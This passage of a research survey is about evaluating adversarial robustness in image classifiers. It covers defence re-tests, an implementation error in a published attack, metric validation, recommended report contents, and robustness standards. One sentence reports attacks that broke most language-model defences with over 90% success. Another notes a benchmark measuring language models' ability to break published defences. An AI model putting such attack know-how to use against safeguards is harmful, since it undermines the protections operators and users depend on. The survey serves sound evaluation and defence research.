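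Recent re-tests follow the same pattern. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives a network an extra "dummy" class for each real one. Training steers adversarial examples into the dummy partner of their true class, and the classifier converts the dummy label back to the real one. AutoAttack searches for an input that scores any other class above the true one. The dummy partner is the easiest class to raise, so the classifier converts AutoAttack's apparent successes back into correct answers. An attack that lowered the scores of both the true class and its dummy partner reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%.

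*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, whereas the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

These counts don't show what share of all defences would fail, because outsiders tend to pick defences they expect to break and seldom publish attempts that don't succeed. The ICLR sample is better because it covered a whole category at one conference, but it is small and old. AutoAttack's results on 49 networks give a more balanced picture. About a quarter of the published figures for those networks were too high by more than ten points.

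Outside re-tests may also become easier. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models can break published image defences without help. Talluri reports that the best system in 2025 succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real defence code, while another model succeeded on 54% and 21% respectively.

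### A re-test with its own mistake

Outsiders also make errors, and they have an interest in dramatic results. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that reads each image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. The version they released was 61.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% accurate on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. That November, researchers who re-tested it reported that an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

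Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports that each round of the attack mistakenly measured the 8/255 budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The changes to the image reached about 30/255 after four rounds and could grow to 160/255 over the maximum of 20 rounds. The re-testers confirmed the mistake as soon as Fort reported it.

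They then corrected the attack and worked with a second team that had built its own. The table shows how accuracy fell as the first team strengthened its attack.

| Attack, at the correct budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples built on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random components | 27.5% | 19.5% |
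| The same, with more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The second team's attack reduced accuracy to 13.8% and 15.9%. Two separately built attacks with similar results are better evidence than either alone. Fort's attack, at the correct budget, left accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, but it was run against a stronger version of the defence. All sides measured accuracy well below the AutoAttack figure and well above zero.

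Fort also argued that some of the attack's successes shouldn't count, because the attack changed what people saw in the images. A lecture audience labelled an altered image of a house "road" and an altered image of the sea "mountain", as the classifier did. The audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes, so this doesn't show how often the attack changes what people see.

Both sides had a stake in the result, but Fort could inspect the attack code and the re-testers could run the defence. Being able to check each other's work did more to correct the record than neutrality could have. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that one program save the altered images and a separate program test them against the original data and defence.

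### Researchers who test their own metrics

Few metrics have been tested independently of their developers. Silva and colleagues tried their own composite score on one intrusion detector. Talluri compared RDI with AutoAttack as part of a testing framework that includes RDI, but also warns that RDI's developers had tried it only on convolutional networks. RDI's developers, who had a competing metric to promote, ran the test in which ROBY did about as well as chance.

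*Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* rejects attack success rate at a single budget because the results at 2/255 and 8/255 contradicted each other, and recommends its own estimate of likely damage instead. That estimate picked the network with the lowest attack success rate at every perturbation size, which readers could already see from the success-rate curve. The new metric therefore agrees with the curve in an easy case. A harder test would use networks whose curves cross, with an outsider choosing the networks in advance.

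### A minimal report

The overlap between the metrics and the mistakes in past evaluations together suggest what a robustness report should contain.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Counts | Test inputs (N), initially correct inputs (C), and correct answers overturned (S) at each budget |
| Perturbation sizes | The smallest successful change found for each input |
| Baseline | Clean accuracy of the same network design without the defence |
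| Threat model | Distance, budget, input scale, and the attacker's goal and knowledge |
| Attack | Steps, restarts and queries; what counts as success over several attempts; whether it covered initial errors; any attack designed for this defence |
| Uncertainty | Sampling error, plus the spread over repeated runs if the classifier or attack is random |
| Files | The trained network, the altered inputs and the checking program |

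The report doesn't need separate lines for the three rates, because readers can calculate them from the counts. For classifiers with random components, it should also give average accuracy over several runs, since C and S change from run to run.

The standard error of a rate p is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the rate's denominator. For an adversarial accuracy of 51% on 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point. With 1,000 images it is about three points, and with 100 it is about ten.

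Zhang and colleagues used 100 images and reported 11.3% ± 2.5 on CIFAR-10, where the 2.5 is the standard deviation over ten runs. The choice of images adds a margin of error of about six points, which is far too small to explain a fall from 61.8%. Neither figure accounts for error from a weak attack, which always makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

Comparing a defended network with an undefended baseline shows how much clean accuracy the defence loses, and the result depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-100, Bunzel found an average loss of 17.5 points against undefended networks of the same or a related design. The average loss rises to 29.5 points against the best undefended network of any design, and falls to 14.0 points for the ten defended networks with a baseline of exactly the same design. Bunzel does not combine this loss with adversarial accuracy in a single score, since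 a buyer may value the two differently.

HEART's guidance also says testers should report performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as perturbation size or number of queries. The counts at several perturbation budgets show how performance changes with size. An operator whose attackers pay for each query also needs counts by number of queries.

### What standards and the law ask for

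Official documents require much less detail. Wang and colleagues reviewed 15 standards and found that robustness is widely defined as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard on software quality, changed "ability" to "degree", which implies that robustness is something to measure.

Read literally, this definition favours measuring the share of correct answers that a classifier keeps under attack, which is 1 minus the attack success rate. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 40% to 38% would then count as more robust than one that falls from 90% to 60%, because it keeps 95% of its correct answers rather than 67%, even though it is right far less often under attack. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, defines robust classification as consistently classifying known inputs and inputs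 within a certain range of them, which is closer to adversarial accuracy. The standards also differ on whether robustness is part of reliability or the reverse.

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) describes methods and processes for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The 2022 draft of its second part distinguishes local robustness, around particular inputs, from global robustness, across all possible inputs. The four common metrics average local results over a test set, so they don't establish global robustness in this sense.

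NIST AI 100-2e2025, the US standards agency's document on adversarial machine learning, is a taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures. It can help a tester describe a threat model in standard terms, but it doesn't determine which metric to use.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it names adversarial examples among the threats to address. It sets no perturbation budget, robustness metric or pass mark. Talluri cites a legal analysis that found difficulties in turning the article's terms into technical standards. If a supplier quoted high accuracy under a weak attack and a buyer demanded a certificate, they could not settle which measure was right from the article's text alone.
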